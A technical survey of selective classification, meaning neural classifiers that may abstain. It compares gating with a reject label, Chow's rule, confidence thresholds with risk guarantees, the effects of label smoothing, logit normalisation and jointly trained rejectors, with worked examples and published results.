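# Gating and direct rejection: two ways to train neural classifiers that abstain

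## Classifiers that may decline to answer, and two ways to define them

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. Normally it has to choose a class every time, even when two are about equally likely. A classifier that abstains can instead decline to answer, which is also called rejecting the input. Rejected inputs usually go to a human expert or a slower and more expensive test, and the answers the classifier does give are right more often. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best possible rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems.

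Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020), in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, give the example of a physician who must decide whether a breast mass is benign or malignant. Often an ultrasound image is enough. In subtler cases the physician doesn't decide from the ultrasound, but refers the patient to a specialist or recommends a CT scan. A classifier that reads ultrasound images could do the same. Abstaining is worthwhile because it does much less harm than a wrong answer. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, point out that a wrong diagnosis can endanger the patient, while abstaining typically requires some additional laboratory tests. They make the same point about a bank's spoken-dialogue system, where a misunderstanding might cancel a customer's credit card and an abstention only brings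 in a human operator.

More training data often won't remove the need to abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), gives two reasons. The features may not determine the class, as when benign and malignant masses look alike on ultrasound, or the true relation may lie outside the family of functions that the model can represent. The survey calls rejection for either reason ambiguity rejection. Novelty rejection is for inputs unlike anything in the training set, such as the readings of a broken sensor. The theory below is about ambiguity, because an ordinary classifier learns how likely each class is given the input but little about how usual the input is.

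### Coverage, two kinds of error, and three goals

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 scans through an abstaining classifier, which labels 800 of them and gets 40 of those labels wrong. Its coverage, the share of inputs that it answers, is 80%. Its selective risk, the error rate among answered inputs only, is 40 out of 800, or 5%. Its raw error, the share of all inputs that it answers wrongly, is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. The three quantities always satisfy

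raw error = selective risk × coverage.

Papers use the word "error" for both raw error and selective risk, so readers need to check which one a result refers to. Gangrade and colleagues, for instance, limit the raw error and mention that others condition on acceptance, which gives the selective risk. Neither figure is very informative without the coverage, because a classifier can bring its raw error to zero by answering nothing, and can usually get a very low selective risk by answering only a handful of easy inputs.

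Most abstaining classifiers compute a score for each input and accept the input when the score is on the right side of a threshold. Moving the threshold changes the coverage, and plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. At a given coverage, the classifier with the lower curve is better. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) introduced the term "risk-coverage trade-off", as well as "selective classification" for what was previously called "classification with a reject option". Some papers plot accuracy against the rejection rate instead, which gives the same curve with both axes reversed.

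A curve still leaves open where on it to operate, and there are three common ways to decide. If a rejection has a known price, one can charge 1 for every error and c for every rejection, and minimise

raw error + c × (1 − coverage).

If the specialists have time for only a fifth of the scans, the natural goal is to minimize risk while keeping coverage at 80% or more. If a regulator or a hospital board tolerates only so many mistakes, the goal is to maximize coverage within that limit. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) call the first version the bounded-abstention model and the second, which limits selective risk, the bounded-improvement model.

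### A gate beside the classifier, or a reject label inside it

The gating formulation uses two functions. The classifier f(x) names one of the K classes, and the gate g(x) is 1 or 0. The system outputs f(x) when g(x) = 1 and rejects x when g(x) = 0. In this notation

- coverage = P(g(X) = 1),
- raw error = P(f(X) ≠ Y and g(X) = 1),
- selective risk = P(f(X) ≠ Y, given that g(X) = 1).

In practice a trained gate usually outputs a real number, which a threshold turns into 1 or 0.

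The direct formulation uses one function h(x) and no separate gate. The possible values of h(x) are the K classes and "reject", so a neural network implements it with K + 1 output scores. In the definition that Mao, Mohri and Zhong use, the network rejects x when the score of the extra output is at least as high as every class score, and otherwise predicts the class with the highest score.

A correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of c, whether a gate or a reject label produced the rejection.

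Gangrade and colleagues show that each formulation can reproduce the other exactly. Given a gate and a classifier f, let Γ be the set of inputs that the gate accepts, Πₖ the set that f labels k, and Sₖ the overlap of Πₖ and Γ. No two of the sets Sₖ overlap, because f gives each input one label. A direct classifier that answers k on Sₖ and "reject" everywhere else therefore makes the same decision as the original pair on every input. Conversely, given a direct classifier that answers k on Sₖ, let the gate accept the union of the sets Sₖ, and let f answer k on each Sₖ. Outside the union, f may answer anything, because the gate rejects those inputs.

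So translating between the two definitions, in either direction, preserves the coverage, the raw error, the selective risk and the total cost. Only the label that f would have given to a rejected input is lost. That label might interest the specialist who receives the case, but none of the three goals depends on it.

### Chow's rule

The best possible decisions are also the same in both formulations, and they are easy to derive if one knows the true class probabilities. Fix an input x and let p(x) be the probability of its likeliest class. Naming that class costs 1 − p(x) on average, and naming any other class costs at least as much. Rejecting costs c. The cheaper choice is therefore to reject when 1 − p(x) > c, which is to say when

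p(x) < 1 − c,

and to name the likeliest class otherwise. The total expected cost is an average of these per-input costs, so a rule that makes the cheapest choice at every x has the lowest total. This is Chow's rule.

With two classes, p(x) is never below one half, so rejecting cannot lower the expected cost if a rejection costs 0.5 or more. Hendrickx and colleagues give this limit as the average cost of guessing at random. The same reasoning gives a limit of 1 − 1/K for K classes, since the most likely class has a probability of at least 1/K. With ten classes, rejecting can lower the expected cost whenever a rejection costs less than 0.9.

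*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the two-class version of Chow's rule using the probability of the positive class. The classifier answers "positive" above 1 − c, answers "negative" below c, and rejects in between. At c = 0.2, it answers "positive" for any probability above 0.8, whether 0.88 or 0.96. A learner can therefore follow the rule perfectly without estimating probabilities well, as long as it puts each input on the correct side of the cut-offs. This is much of the case for training a rejector, because finding a boundary may be easier than estimating a probability everywhere.

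Chow's rule starts from a cost, but the other two goals lead to the same kind of rule. Suppose that a classifier accepts a group of inputs whose most likely class has probability 0.70 and rejects an equally common group whose most likely class has probability 0.95. Swapping the two groups keeps the coverage the same and lowers the error rate on the accepted group from 30% to 5%. An optimal rule leaves no such swap to make, so it has to rank inputs by p(x) and accept from the top until it reaches the coverage floor or the error ceiling. If many inputs tie exactly at the cut-off, it may have to accept only some of them, chosen at random. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the preprint of the paper by Franc and colleagues, proves that the three models share one prediction strategy.

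All of this assumes that p(x) is the true probability. A network only has an estimate, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate for scores estimated from data. The simplest practical method still applies a threshold to the network's largest class probability, known as the softmax response. Most experiments on trained abstention essentially measure how much performance is lost by doing this.

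### A worked example

Gangrade and colleagues give an example simple enough to solve by hand. The input x is uniform on [0, 1], there are two classes, and the probability of class 1 at x is x itself. The class is therefore almost certain when x is near 0 or 1, and both classes are equally likely at x = 0.5. A classifier that must always answer does best by choosing class 1 when x is above 0.5 and class 2 otherwise, which makes it wrong a quarter of the time.

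By the ranking argument, the best abstaining classifier accepts inputs from the two ends. Let it accept x ≤ t and x > 1 − t. The coverage is then 2t. At the lower end it answers class 2 and is wrong with probability x, which contributes ∫₀ᵗ x dx = t²/2 to the raw error. The upper end contributes the same amount, so the raw error is t². Writing e for the raw error gives t = √e, and hence

best coverage at raw error e = 2√e.

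Dividing e by this coverage gives a selective risk of √e/2. At e = 0.01, the classifier answers 20% of inputs and is wrong on 5% of those. In this example the selective risk is a quarter of the coverage, so the risk–coverage curve is a straight line from 0 to 25% at full coverage.

Here, a 1% ceiling on raw error allows 20% coverage, but the same ceiling on selective risk allows only 4%.

Now put a cost of c = 0.1 on each rejection. A gate, a reject label and a threshold can all carry out the best policy:

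- The gate accepts x when its distance from 0.5 is at least 0.4, and the classifier beside it names class 1 above one half and class 2 below.
- The direct classifier has the scores x for class 1, 1 − x for class 2 and a constant 0.9 for "reject", and it takes the highest.
- The threshold accepts x when the larger of x and 1 − x is at least 0.9, as Chow's rule requires.

Each accepts inputs up to 0.1 and from 0.9 upwards, and rejects the 80% in between. (They may disagree at exactly 0.1 and 0.9, which have zero probability.) The total loss is 0.01 for errors plus 0.1 × 0.8 for rejections, or 0.09. Rejecting everything would give a loss of 0.10, and answering everything 0.25.

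Other costs move the cut-offs. The total cost is t² + c(1 − 2t), which is smallest at t = c:

| Cost of a rejection | Coverage | Raw error | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 0.0475 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 1% | 5% | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 4% | 10% | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 9% | 15% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |

The selective risk in each row is half the rejection cost. The cost sets the error probability of the least certain input that the classifier accepts, and the other accepted inputs have lower error probabilities. A rejection cost of 0.1 therefore does not mean that 10% of the answers will be wrong.

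This also explains a remark in Chow's abstract, that one can evaluate the error rate directly from the reject function. When the cost rises slightly above s, the newly accepted inputs are wrong with probability s. Adding up these errors as s rises from 0 to c gives the raw error rate at cost c. Coverage here grows by 2 for each unit of cost, so the error rate is ∫₀ᶜ 2s ds = c², as in the table. With exact probabilities, one could therefore work out the error rate from the rejection rates, without any labelled test examples.

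### What the equivalence leaves open

The translation between the formulations works for sets of inputs, but the functions needed to mark out those sets may be more complicated in one formulation than in the other. One formulation may therefore be easier for a learner that can use only simple functions. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, turn a gate into a reject score by subtracting the gate's output from the highest class score. Even if the class scores and the gate are linear functions, the reject score is in general not linear, because taking a maximum puts a kink in it.

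They build a counterexample on this. Inputs lie in a disk, and a straight line cuts off a region where each label is equally likely to be either class. In the rest of the disk, a different straight line separates the two classes perfectly. A linear gate and a linear classifier can solve this problem with one line each, but a direct classifier with three linear scores cannot. To get the labels right, its two class scores must be a linear function and its negative. The reject score must then equal the absolute value of that function all along the border of the random-label region. The absolute value has a kink where the two lines cross, so no linear score can match it.

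The counterexample is correct, but it doesn't show that gates are generally simpler. In the uniform example the direct classifier has the advantage, since its three scores, x, 1 − x and 0.9, are all linear. A linear gate on the same input can accept only one side of a single point, so it cannot accept both ends. At 20% coverage it would have to accept a region such as x > 0.8, with a selective risk of 10%, compared with 5% for the direct classifier. A deep network's hidden layers can learn the kinks needed in either case, so for the methods in this field the choice between a gate and a reject label is mainly a choice about training.

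The two formulations differ in how they are trained. Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of errors, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. Both formulations therefore need a surrogate loss, a smooth function to minimise in place of the count. In the gating formulation, an error occurs only if the gate accepts and the classifier is wrong, so the surrogate has to handle a product of decisions by two functions. The direct formulation looks more like ordinary classification with one class added, but no training example has the label "reject", so the loss has to encourage that output in some other way.

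A designer can also train a gate after the classifier or together with it. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, training the gate afterwards lets the designer keep an existing classifier, but that classifier's training cannot account for which inputs the gate will reject. They note that joint training allows the two to adapt to each other, but takes more computation and requires an algorithm designed for that particular pair.

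### How authors sort the methods

The terminology is not settled. The thesis *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) calls gating the "predictor-rejector" formulation and the reject label the "score-based" one. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), another thesis, lets the model output a special reject symbol, which resembles the direct formulation, but uses a gating function computed from the classifier to produce that symbol.

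The disagreement is sharpest over Deep Gamblers, a 2019 method whose network has one extra output for abstention. Gangrade and colleagues classify it as gating, along with SelectiveNet, which has a separate selection head. This fits their experiments, where they tuned a threshold on the extra output alone, as one would with a gate. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) likewise treats the probability of the extra class as the selection function. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) classifies by architecture instead, putting Deep Gamblers in a "learn-to-abstain" family defined by the added class. Hendrickx and colleagues call both SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers "integrated" rejectors, because predictor and rejector form a single model. They cite Deep Gamblers beside methods that train on artificial outliers, although it uses none. *Know When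 to Abstain* (2025) groups the two designs into one line of work, described as "a rejection logit or head".

Papers also disagree about how to classify the older work. Gangrade and colleagues trace the direct formulation to Marten Wegkamp and co-authors, but complain that the resulting methods allow only very restricted rejection rules, such as rejecting when a two-class probability is close to one half. They see the plain confidence threshold as a descendant of that work. In *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, Mao and colleagues list several of the same Wegkamp papers as confidence-based methods and credit the score-based formulation to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

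This report groups methods by what training produces. A method counts as gating if it learns a separate function for accepting or rejecting inputs, even if that function shares nearly all its layers with the classifier, as in SelectiveNet. A method counts as direct rejection if it gives the network a reject output alongside the classes, even if users later put a threshold on that output, as with Deep Gamblers. Putting a threshold on an ordinary classifier's confidence belongs to neither group, because it involves no training to reject, and it is the baseline that both kinds of method need to improve on.

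## Thresholding the confidence of a finished network

Putting a threshold on a finished network's confidence is the baseline for both kinds of trained method. Researchers were already doing it in the 1980s.

LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained a network to read the digits of US zip codes. It had one output per digit, and they accepted an answer only if the highest output was above one threshold, the second highest was below another, and the gap between them was above a third. With no rejections, the network misread 3.4% of the test digits. To get the error rate down to 1%, they had to reject 5.7% of the test digits (9% of the handwritten ones). They chose the thresholds on the test set itself, as they pointed out, so these figures are probably a little optimistic.

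Later work chose the threshold more systematically. Cordella, De Stefano and colleagues (1995), in *A Method for Improving Classification Reliability of Multi-layer Perceptrons*, let the user define a performance function of the recognition, error and rejection rates, and chose the threshold that maximised it. De Stefano, Sansone and Vento (2000), in *To reject or not to reject*, extended the method to three types of neural network, each with its own reliability score. *Classification Reliability and Reject Option*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Naples, describes scoring novelty and ambiguity separately and then combining the scores, for example by taking the lower one.

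Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to modern image classifiers. Their main score was one they called softmax response, which they said had been part of neural-network folklore for years. They also tried a more compute-intensive score, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the top output varies. The two scores performed almost equally well on the small images of the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, at 60% coverage softmax response gave 10% error and the second score gave more than 20%.

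### Softmax response, margin and entropy

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Softmax response is the largest pₖ. The margin is the largest pₖ minus the second largest. Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, measures how widely the network spreads its probability, so low entropy means high confidence.

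All three scores rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose one input has outputs 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, and another has 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Softmax response ranks them equally. The second input ranks as more confident by margin (0.25 against 0.02), and the first by entropy (0.78 against 1.04). If the outputs were the true class probabilities, each prediction would be wrong half the time, so the tie would be correct under Chow's rule. But the outputs are only estimates, so one of the other scores may order the inputs better.

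Setting a threshold for a chosen coverage requires no labels. For 80% coverage, one scores a batch of typical inputs and puts the threshold at the 20th percentile. Meeting a limit on selective risk requires labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on, because its error rate on its training data is usually lower than on new data. LeCun's network misread 1.1% of its training digits. One sorts the held-out examples by score, calculates the error rate on those above each possible threshold, and takes the lowest threshold that meets the limit.

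### A guarantee on the risk

The trouble with this recipe is luck. A threshold may look safe only because the held-out sample happened to contain few errors above it. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore replaced the observed error rate with an upper bound. If a threshold accepts n held-out examples and the network gets k of them wrong, the bound b is the solution of

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′.

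The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors when the true error rate is b. So b is high enough that a result this good would have only a small probability, δ′.

Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, searches for the threshold by repeated halving:

1. Sort the m held-out examples by score and try the threshold in the middle.
2. Calculate b for the examples above it.
3. If b is below the target risk, try a lower threshold, which accepts more inputs. Otherwise try a higher one.
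4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, for about log₂ m steps.

The bound computed at each step could fail, so the algorithm divides the permitted failure probability δ by the number of steps to get δ′. By the paper's theorem, all the bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score, though a bad score will reduce coverage.

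With 5,000 held-out examples there are 13 steps, and at δ = 0.001 a threshold that accepts 1,000 examples without error still has a bound of 0.94%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used δ = 0.001 throughout. They ran the search on half of each validation set and measured the results on the other half. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are standard image networks. In "top-5" scoring, an answer is correct if the true class is among the five classes the network rates most likely.

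| Data and network | Coverage at 2% target | Test error | Coverage at 5% target | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 84.7% | 1.5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 21.3% | 1.9% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 23.2% | 1.3% | 42.8% | 4.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet top-5, VGG-16 | 53.5% | 1.8% | 82.6% | 5.0% |
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 1.9% | 88.5% | 4.6% |

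On CIFAR-10, the network's error rate was about 6.5% at full coverage. With a 1% error target, coverage was still 78.6%. The test error stayed below the target in every reported experiment.

The paper's bounds are nevertheless tighter than its own equation allows. In the 1% experiment on CIFAR-10, the search accepted about 3,911 examples with about 31 errors. At the stated confidence, the equation gives a bound of roughly 1.5% for those counts, not the 0.99% in the paper. For the best-known result, 2% top-5 error on ImageNet at almost 60% coverage, it gives about 2.3%. The method is unaffected, but a real 99.9% guarantee would have required somewhat lower coverage than the table reports.

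Geifman and El-Yaniv regarded this work as a first step. They thought it reasonable to assume that the best possible coverage required training the classifier and the rejection function together.

### Why cross-entropy gives a usable score

Geifman and El-Yaniv also said they knew of no rigorous explanation for softmax response, but the training loss provides a good part of one. The cross-entropy loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true class. Suppose that 70% of the inputs that look like x belong to class A and 30% to class B. The average loss on these inputs is then −0.7 log p_A − 0.3 log p_B, which is smallest at p_A = 0.7. In general, the exact minimiser of cross-entropy outputs the true class probabilities, and thresholding the softmax response is optimal when the network outputs those probabilities.

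Real networks do not reach the minimiser. They train on limited data and can keep lowering the loss on images they already classify correctly just by scaling up the logits. This scaling is one source of overconfidence, where the predicted probabilities exceed the actual accuracy. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* lists overconfidence as the drawback of softmax response.

Poor calibration is less of a drawback than it sounds, because thresholding depends only on the order of the scores. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, give the extreme example of raising every true top probability to the thousandth power, which ruins the probabilities but leaves the ranking perfect. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, found that networks with very confident outputs tended to rank their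 answers well. The networks that ranked poorly were more often underconfident, although Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to explain the problem. Ranking suffers when confidence is uneven, so that a network scores its mistakes too high relative to its correct answers.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, a common training technique, produces this unevenness. It replaces the usual training targets, 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, with 1 − α + α/K for the true class and α/K for each of the others, where K is the number of classes and α sets the amount of smoothing. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001. Label smoothing often improves accuracy slightly, and it is so standard in ImageNet training that some papers don't mention it.

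At first sight it should be harmless. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would output (1 − α) times the true probability plus a constant, which preserves the order. But no network fits all inputs equally well. Xia and colleagues compared the gradients of the two losses with respect to the logit of the predicted class. If e is the true probability that the prediction is wrong, label smoothing adds

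α(1 − e) − α/K

to the gradient, and gradient descent pushes the logit down by a corresponding amount. Take two inputs with the same softmax response, one with a 5% chance of error and the other with a 40% chance. At α = 0.1, the downward push is about 0.095 on the first and 0.060 on the second. The network therefore loses more confidence on the answer that is more likely to be right.

To test the effect, they trained networks from scratch and varied only α. On ImageNet, smoothing slightly lowered the error at full coverage, but as coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon became worse than the ordinary ones. At a limit of 1% selective risk, every smoothed network had close to zero coverage. The same happened in a street-scene task, where the network labels each pixel.

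The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and kept the most confident 10% of answers, or 9,088. The ordinary network got 168 of these wrong. With α = 0.1 there were 470 errors, and with α = 0.3 there were 905, of which 647 were on sketches.

### Repairing a broken score

Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a network ranks its own answers. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, found a vision transformer that reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage, while EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach even 95% at any coverage. Xia and colleagues note that many of the networks that rank poorly in such surveys were trained with label smoothing. Label smoothing is therefore a likely cause, but mixup, which blends pairs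 of images and their labels, is another candidate because modern training recipes often combine the two.

Cattelan and Silva asked whether one could repair these networks without retraining them. They took 84 finished ImageNet classifiers, used 5,000 validation images to tune various scores, and tested on the other 45,000. Their best method subtracts the mean logit μ from every logit, divides by the size of the resulting vector, and uses the largest entry as the score:

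score = maxₖ (zₖ − μ) / (Σⱼ |zⱼ − μ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Only p needs tuning, and trying whole numbers up to 10 is enough. The predicted class doesn't change.

They also tested temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax and can change how inputs rank by confidence. At T = 0.5, the two inputs tied at 0.50 in the earlier example move to 0.52 and 0.67, so the second, with the wider margin, ranks higher. The usual choice of T maximises the likelihood of held-out labels, but Cattelan and Silva also chose T to minimise the area under the risk–coverage curve. The table gives that area for two of their networks, rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one.

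| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Softmax margin | 0.382 | 0.190 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Softmax response, T tuned for likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Softmax response, T tuned for the curve | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Of the 84 networks, 58 improved appreciably. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, logit normalisation removed 62% of the excess. The network's selective risk had been at least 5% at every coverage, and normalisation lowered it to 2% at 55.3% coverage. On VGG16, no method beat plain softmax response, and normalisation made things slightly worse. Cattelan and Silva therefore fall back on softmax response whenever the tuning images show no gain. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to tune p. After the repairs, a network's accuracy almost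 completely determined how it ranked against the others in selective classification.

Their explanation is that an underconfident network gives some probability to classes it has practically ruled out. Suppose a network gives 0.5 to one class and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others, and on a second image gives nearly all of the rest to a single rival. Softmax response is nearly the same for both. With p = 5, the normalised score is close to 1 for the first image and about 0.87 for the second, because a high power makes the many small logits negligible. Xia and colleagues add that, at the same softmax response, the top logit of a network trained with label smoothing tends to be higher when the answer is wrong, and normalisation lowers the scores of such answers. They found no such difference in networks trained with plain cross-entropy, and normalisation hardly helped those.

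A trained rejector may outperform the raw softmax response of a label-smoothed network only because that baseline is broken. A few hundred labelled images might have fixed it.

More recent results suggest that rescaling does little for a network that already ranks its predictions well. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) applied ordinary temperature scaling to three networks on CIFAR-100. This made the probabilities more accurate but hardly changed the ranking, which fits the VGG16 column above.

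### When the data shift

The 2017 guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. A new camera or a different hospital breaks that assumption, and the threshold may then let through far more errors than the guarantee allows. Rabanser and Papernot measured the accuracy–coverage curve on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data. As the shift grew, the curve fell further below the one an ideal ordering would produce.

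Cattelan and Silva found a similar decline on shifted versions of ImageNet, but it was no larger than one would expect from the drop in accuracy. Logit normalisation, tuned on clean images, kept its advantage. A ResNet-50 with 80.8% accuracy on clean images fell to 58.9% at the second of five corruption levels. Restoring 80.8% accuracy required cutting coverage to 52.3% with softmax response and to 58.6% with the normalised logit. These are the highest coverages possible with each score on the corrupted data, and finding the thresholds that achieve them in practice would take labelled examples of the corruption.

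In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) look for extra information in the layer just before the logits. Their method, CANARY, discards the 512 directions in which that layer's activations vary most, since these largely repeat what softmax response already measures. It then uses the remaining directions to compute the distance from a new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. A large distance means the image is unusual for that class. CANARY converts this distance and the softmax response to percentiles and combines them, with a weight tuned on clean images.

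Shin and Kim tested five networks, each under 77 kinds of shift. CANARY matched or beat softmax response in 382 of the 385 cases, measured by the excess area under the risk–coverage curve. The gains depended heavily on how good softmax response already was. On EfficientNet-B4, where it was weak, the average excess area fell from 0.0875 to 0.0780, but on a vision transformer where it was strong, the area fell only from 0.0582 to 0.0578. On that transformer, plain softmax response beat all 18 of the other existing scores they tried, many of them designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Shin and Kim did not include Cattelan and Silva's normalised logit, so it is unclear which method is better, or whether combining them would help. CANARY also misses errors when a shifted image looks like a typical member of the wrong class, because the distance is then small.

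## A separate rejection function learned with the classifier

A confidence threshold uses the same scores to choose the label and to decide whether to answer. In 2016, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri proposed in *Learning with Rejection* that the gate be a separate function, chosen from its own family of functions and learned at the same time as the classifier. El-Yaniv and Wiener had already used a classifier–gate pair in 2010, but Gangrade and colleagues credit the 2016 work with making the gating formulation popular.

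There are two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. The sign of a real-valued score f(x) gives the predicted label, and the gate accepts x when its own score g(x) is above zero. As before, the loss is 1 for an accepted error and c for a rejection, with c here between 0 and ½. Thresholding is the special case g(x) = |f(x)| − γ, where the gate learns only γ.

### Where a threshold fails

The case for a separate gate rests on a one-dimensional example with a linear classifier. Suppose x is uniform on [0, 1]. Labels are positive or negative with equal probability below 0.2, always positive from 0.2 to 0.5, and always negative above 0.5. The best linear classifier, f(x) = 0.5 − x, has its boundary at 0.5 and is wrong on 10% of inputs, all of them below 0.2.

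These errors lie far from the boundary, where |f(x)| is large. A threshold on |f(x)| therefore rejects inputs near 0.5 first, even though the classifier gets them right. The gate g(x) = x − 0.2 is also linear, and it rejects exactly the inputs whose labels are coin flips.

| Policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Reject the 20% nearest the boundary | 80% | 12.5% | 0.14 |
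| Reject x ≤ 0.2 with a separate gate | 80% | 0% | 0.04 |

A linear score with a threshold always rejects a single band and predicts one label on each side of it. No such band gives a loss below 0.10 here, wherever the classifier's boundary lies.

The example depends on the score |f(x)| being a poor guide to the probability of error. The probability of the most likely class is 0.5 for x below 0.2 and 1 everywhere else, so a model flexible enough to learn the class probabilities could apply Chow's rule and make the same decisions as the separate gate. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc and colleagues prove more generally that the best gate for any fixed classifier is a threshold on that classifier's true probability of error at x. The gate in the example is also such a threshold.

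So the argument is strong for linear models and other restricted families, and it weakens as the model gets better at estimating probabilities. A deep network is far less restricted than a linear model. Its confidence score can still be poor, as it can be after label smoothing, but then the cause is the training, and a simple fix may be enough.

### A convex loss for the pair

As a surrogate for the loss, Cortes and colleagues minimise a convex upper bound on it. An accepted error needs y·f(x) ≤ 0 and g(x) > 0, which makes y·f(x) − g(x) negative. Their main surrogate has one penalty for a low value of this difference and another for a low gate score, and charges whichever is larger:

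max{ 1 + ½(g(x) − y·f(x)), c(1 − g(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0 }.

A surrogate loss is consistent (many papers say "calibrated") if its exact minimiser also makes the best possible decisions. This one is consistent for every c between 0 and ½, and the case c = 0.2 shows why. The proof shows that the minimiser then needs only three pairs of scores (f, g): (2.6, 0.6), (−2.6, 0.6) and (0, −0.96). With these scores, the surrogate loss is 0 for a correct answer, 2.6 for a wrong one and 0.52 for a rejection. These are the original losses of 0, 1 and 0.2 multiplied by 2.6, so choosing the pair with the lowest expected loss at each x reproduces Chow's rule.

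The theorem applies only to the minimiser over all measurable functions, where a threshold on the class probability would also be optimal. The guarantees for restricted families are weaker. One theorem assumes that some classifier and gate in the families together classify every input correctly and never reject, which would make the gate unnecessary. Its conditions, as printed, also contradict each other, because they require the surrogate to be at least c on every rejected input but to shrink to zero as the classifier's score grows, whatever the gate's output. A separate bound for restricted families limits the true cost to the surrogate loss on the training data plus terms that grow with the flexibility of the two families. This protects against overfitting but doesn't show that minimising the surrogate would find the right gate in the example.

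In a second paper from 2016, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Boosting with Abstention*, built classifier and gate together out of many simple rules. Its exponential surrogate is

exp(a(g(x) − y·f(x))) + c·exp(−b·g(x)),

which is consistent if and only if b/a = 2√((1 − c)/c). At c = 0.2 the ratio is 4. This condition becomes important with more than two classes.

### The comparison with a confidence-based method

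The experiments in *Learning with Rejection* used kernel methods, which fit linear functions of transformed inputs, on seven small public data sets. The baseline trained f alone with Bartlett and Wegkamp's double hinge loss and rejected when |f(x)| was small. The table gives average test results at c = 0.25, where rejecting every input would give a loss of 0.25.

| Data set | Loss, threshold | Loss, learned gate | Rejected, threshold | Rejected, learned gate |
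|---|---|---|---|---|
| cod | 0.176 | 0.098 | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| skin | 0.158 | 0.043 | 9.3% | 5.2% |
| banknote | 0.061 | 0.030 | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| haberman | 0.261 | 0.211 | 87.5% | 43.9% |
| pima | 0.241 | 0.171 | 5.5% | 70.0% |
| australian | 0.115 | 0.111 | 13.6% | 17.2% |
| liver | 0.236 | 0.248 | 39.7% | 98.0% |

Cortes and colleagues found the gains statistically significant on the first five datasets. On the liver dataset, the learned gate rejected almost every example and did slightly worse than the threshold.

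On the skin dataset, the baseline gave a wrong answer on 13.5% of all inputs, and the jointly trained classifier and gate did so on 3.0%. Even a perfect gate that rejected 5.2% of inputs could only have lowered the baseline's figure to 8.3%, so the jointly trained classifier must itself have been more accurate. The comparison therefore tests how the classifier is trained as well as how inputs are rejected.

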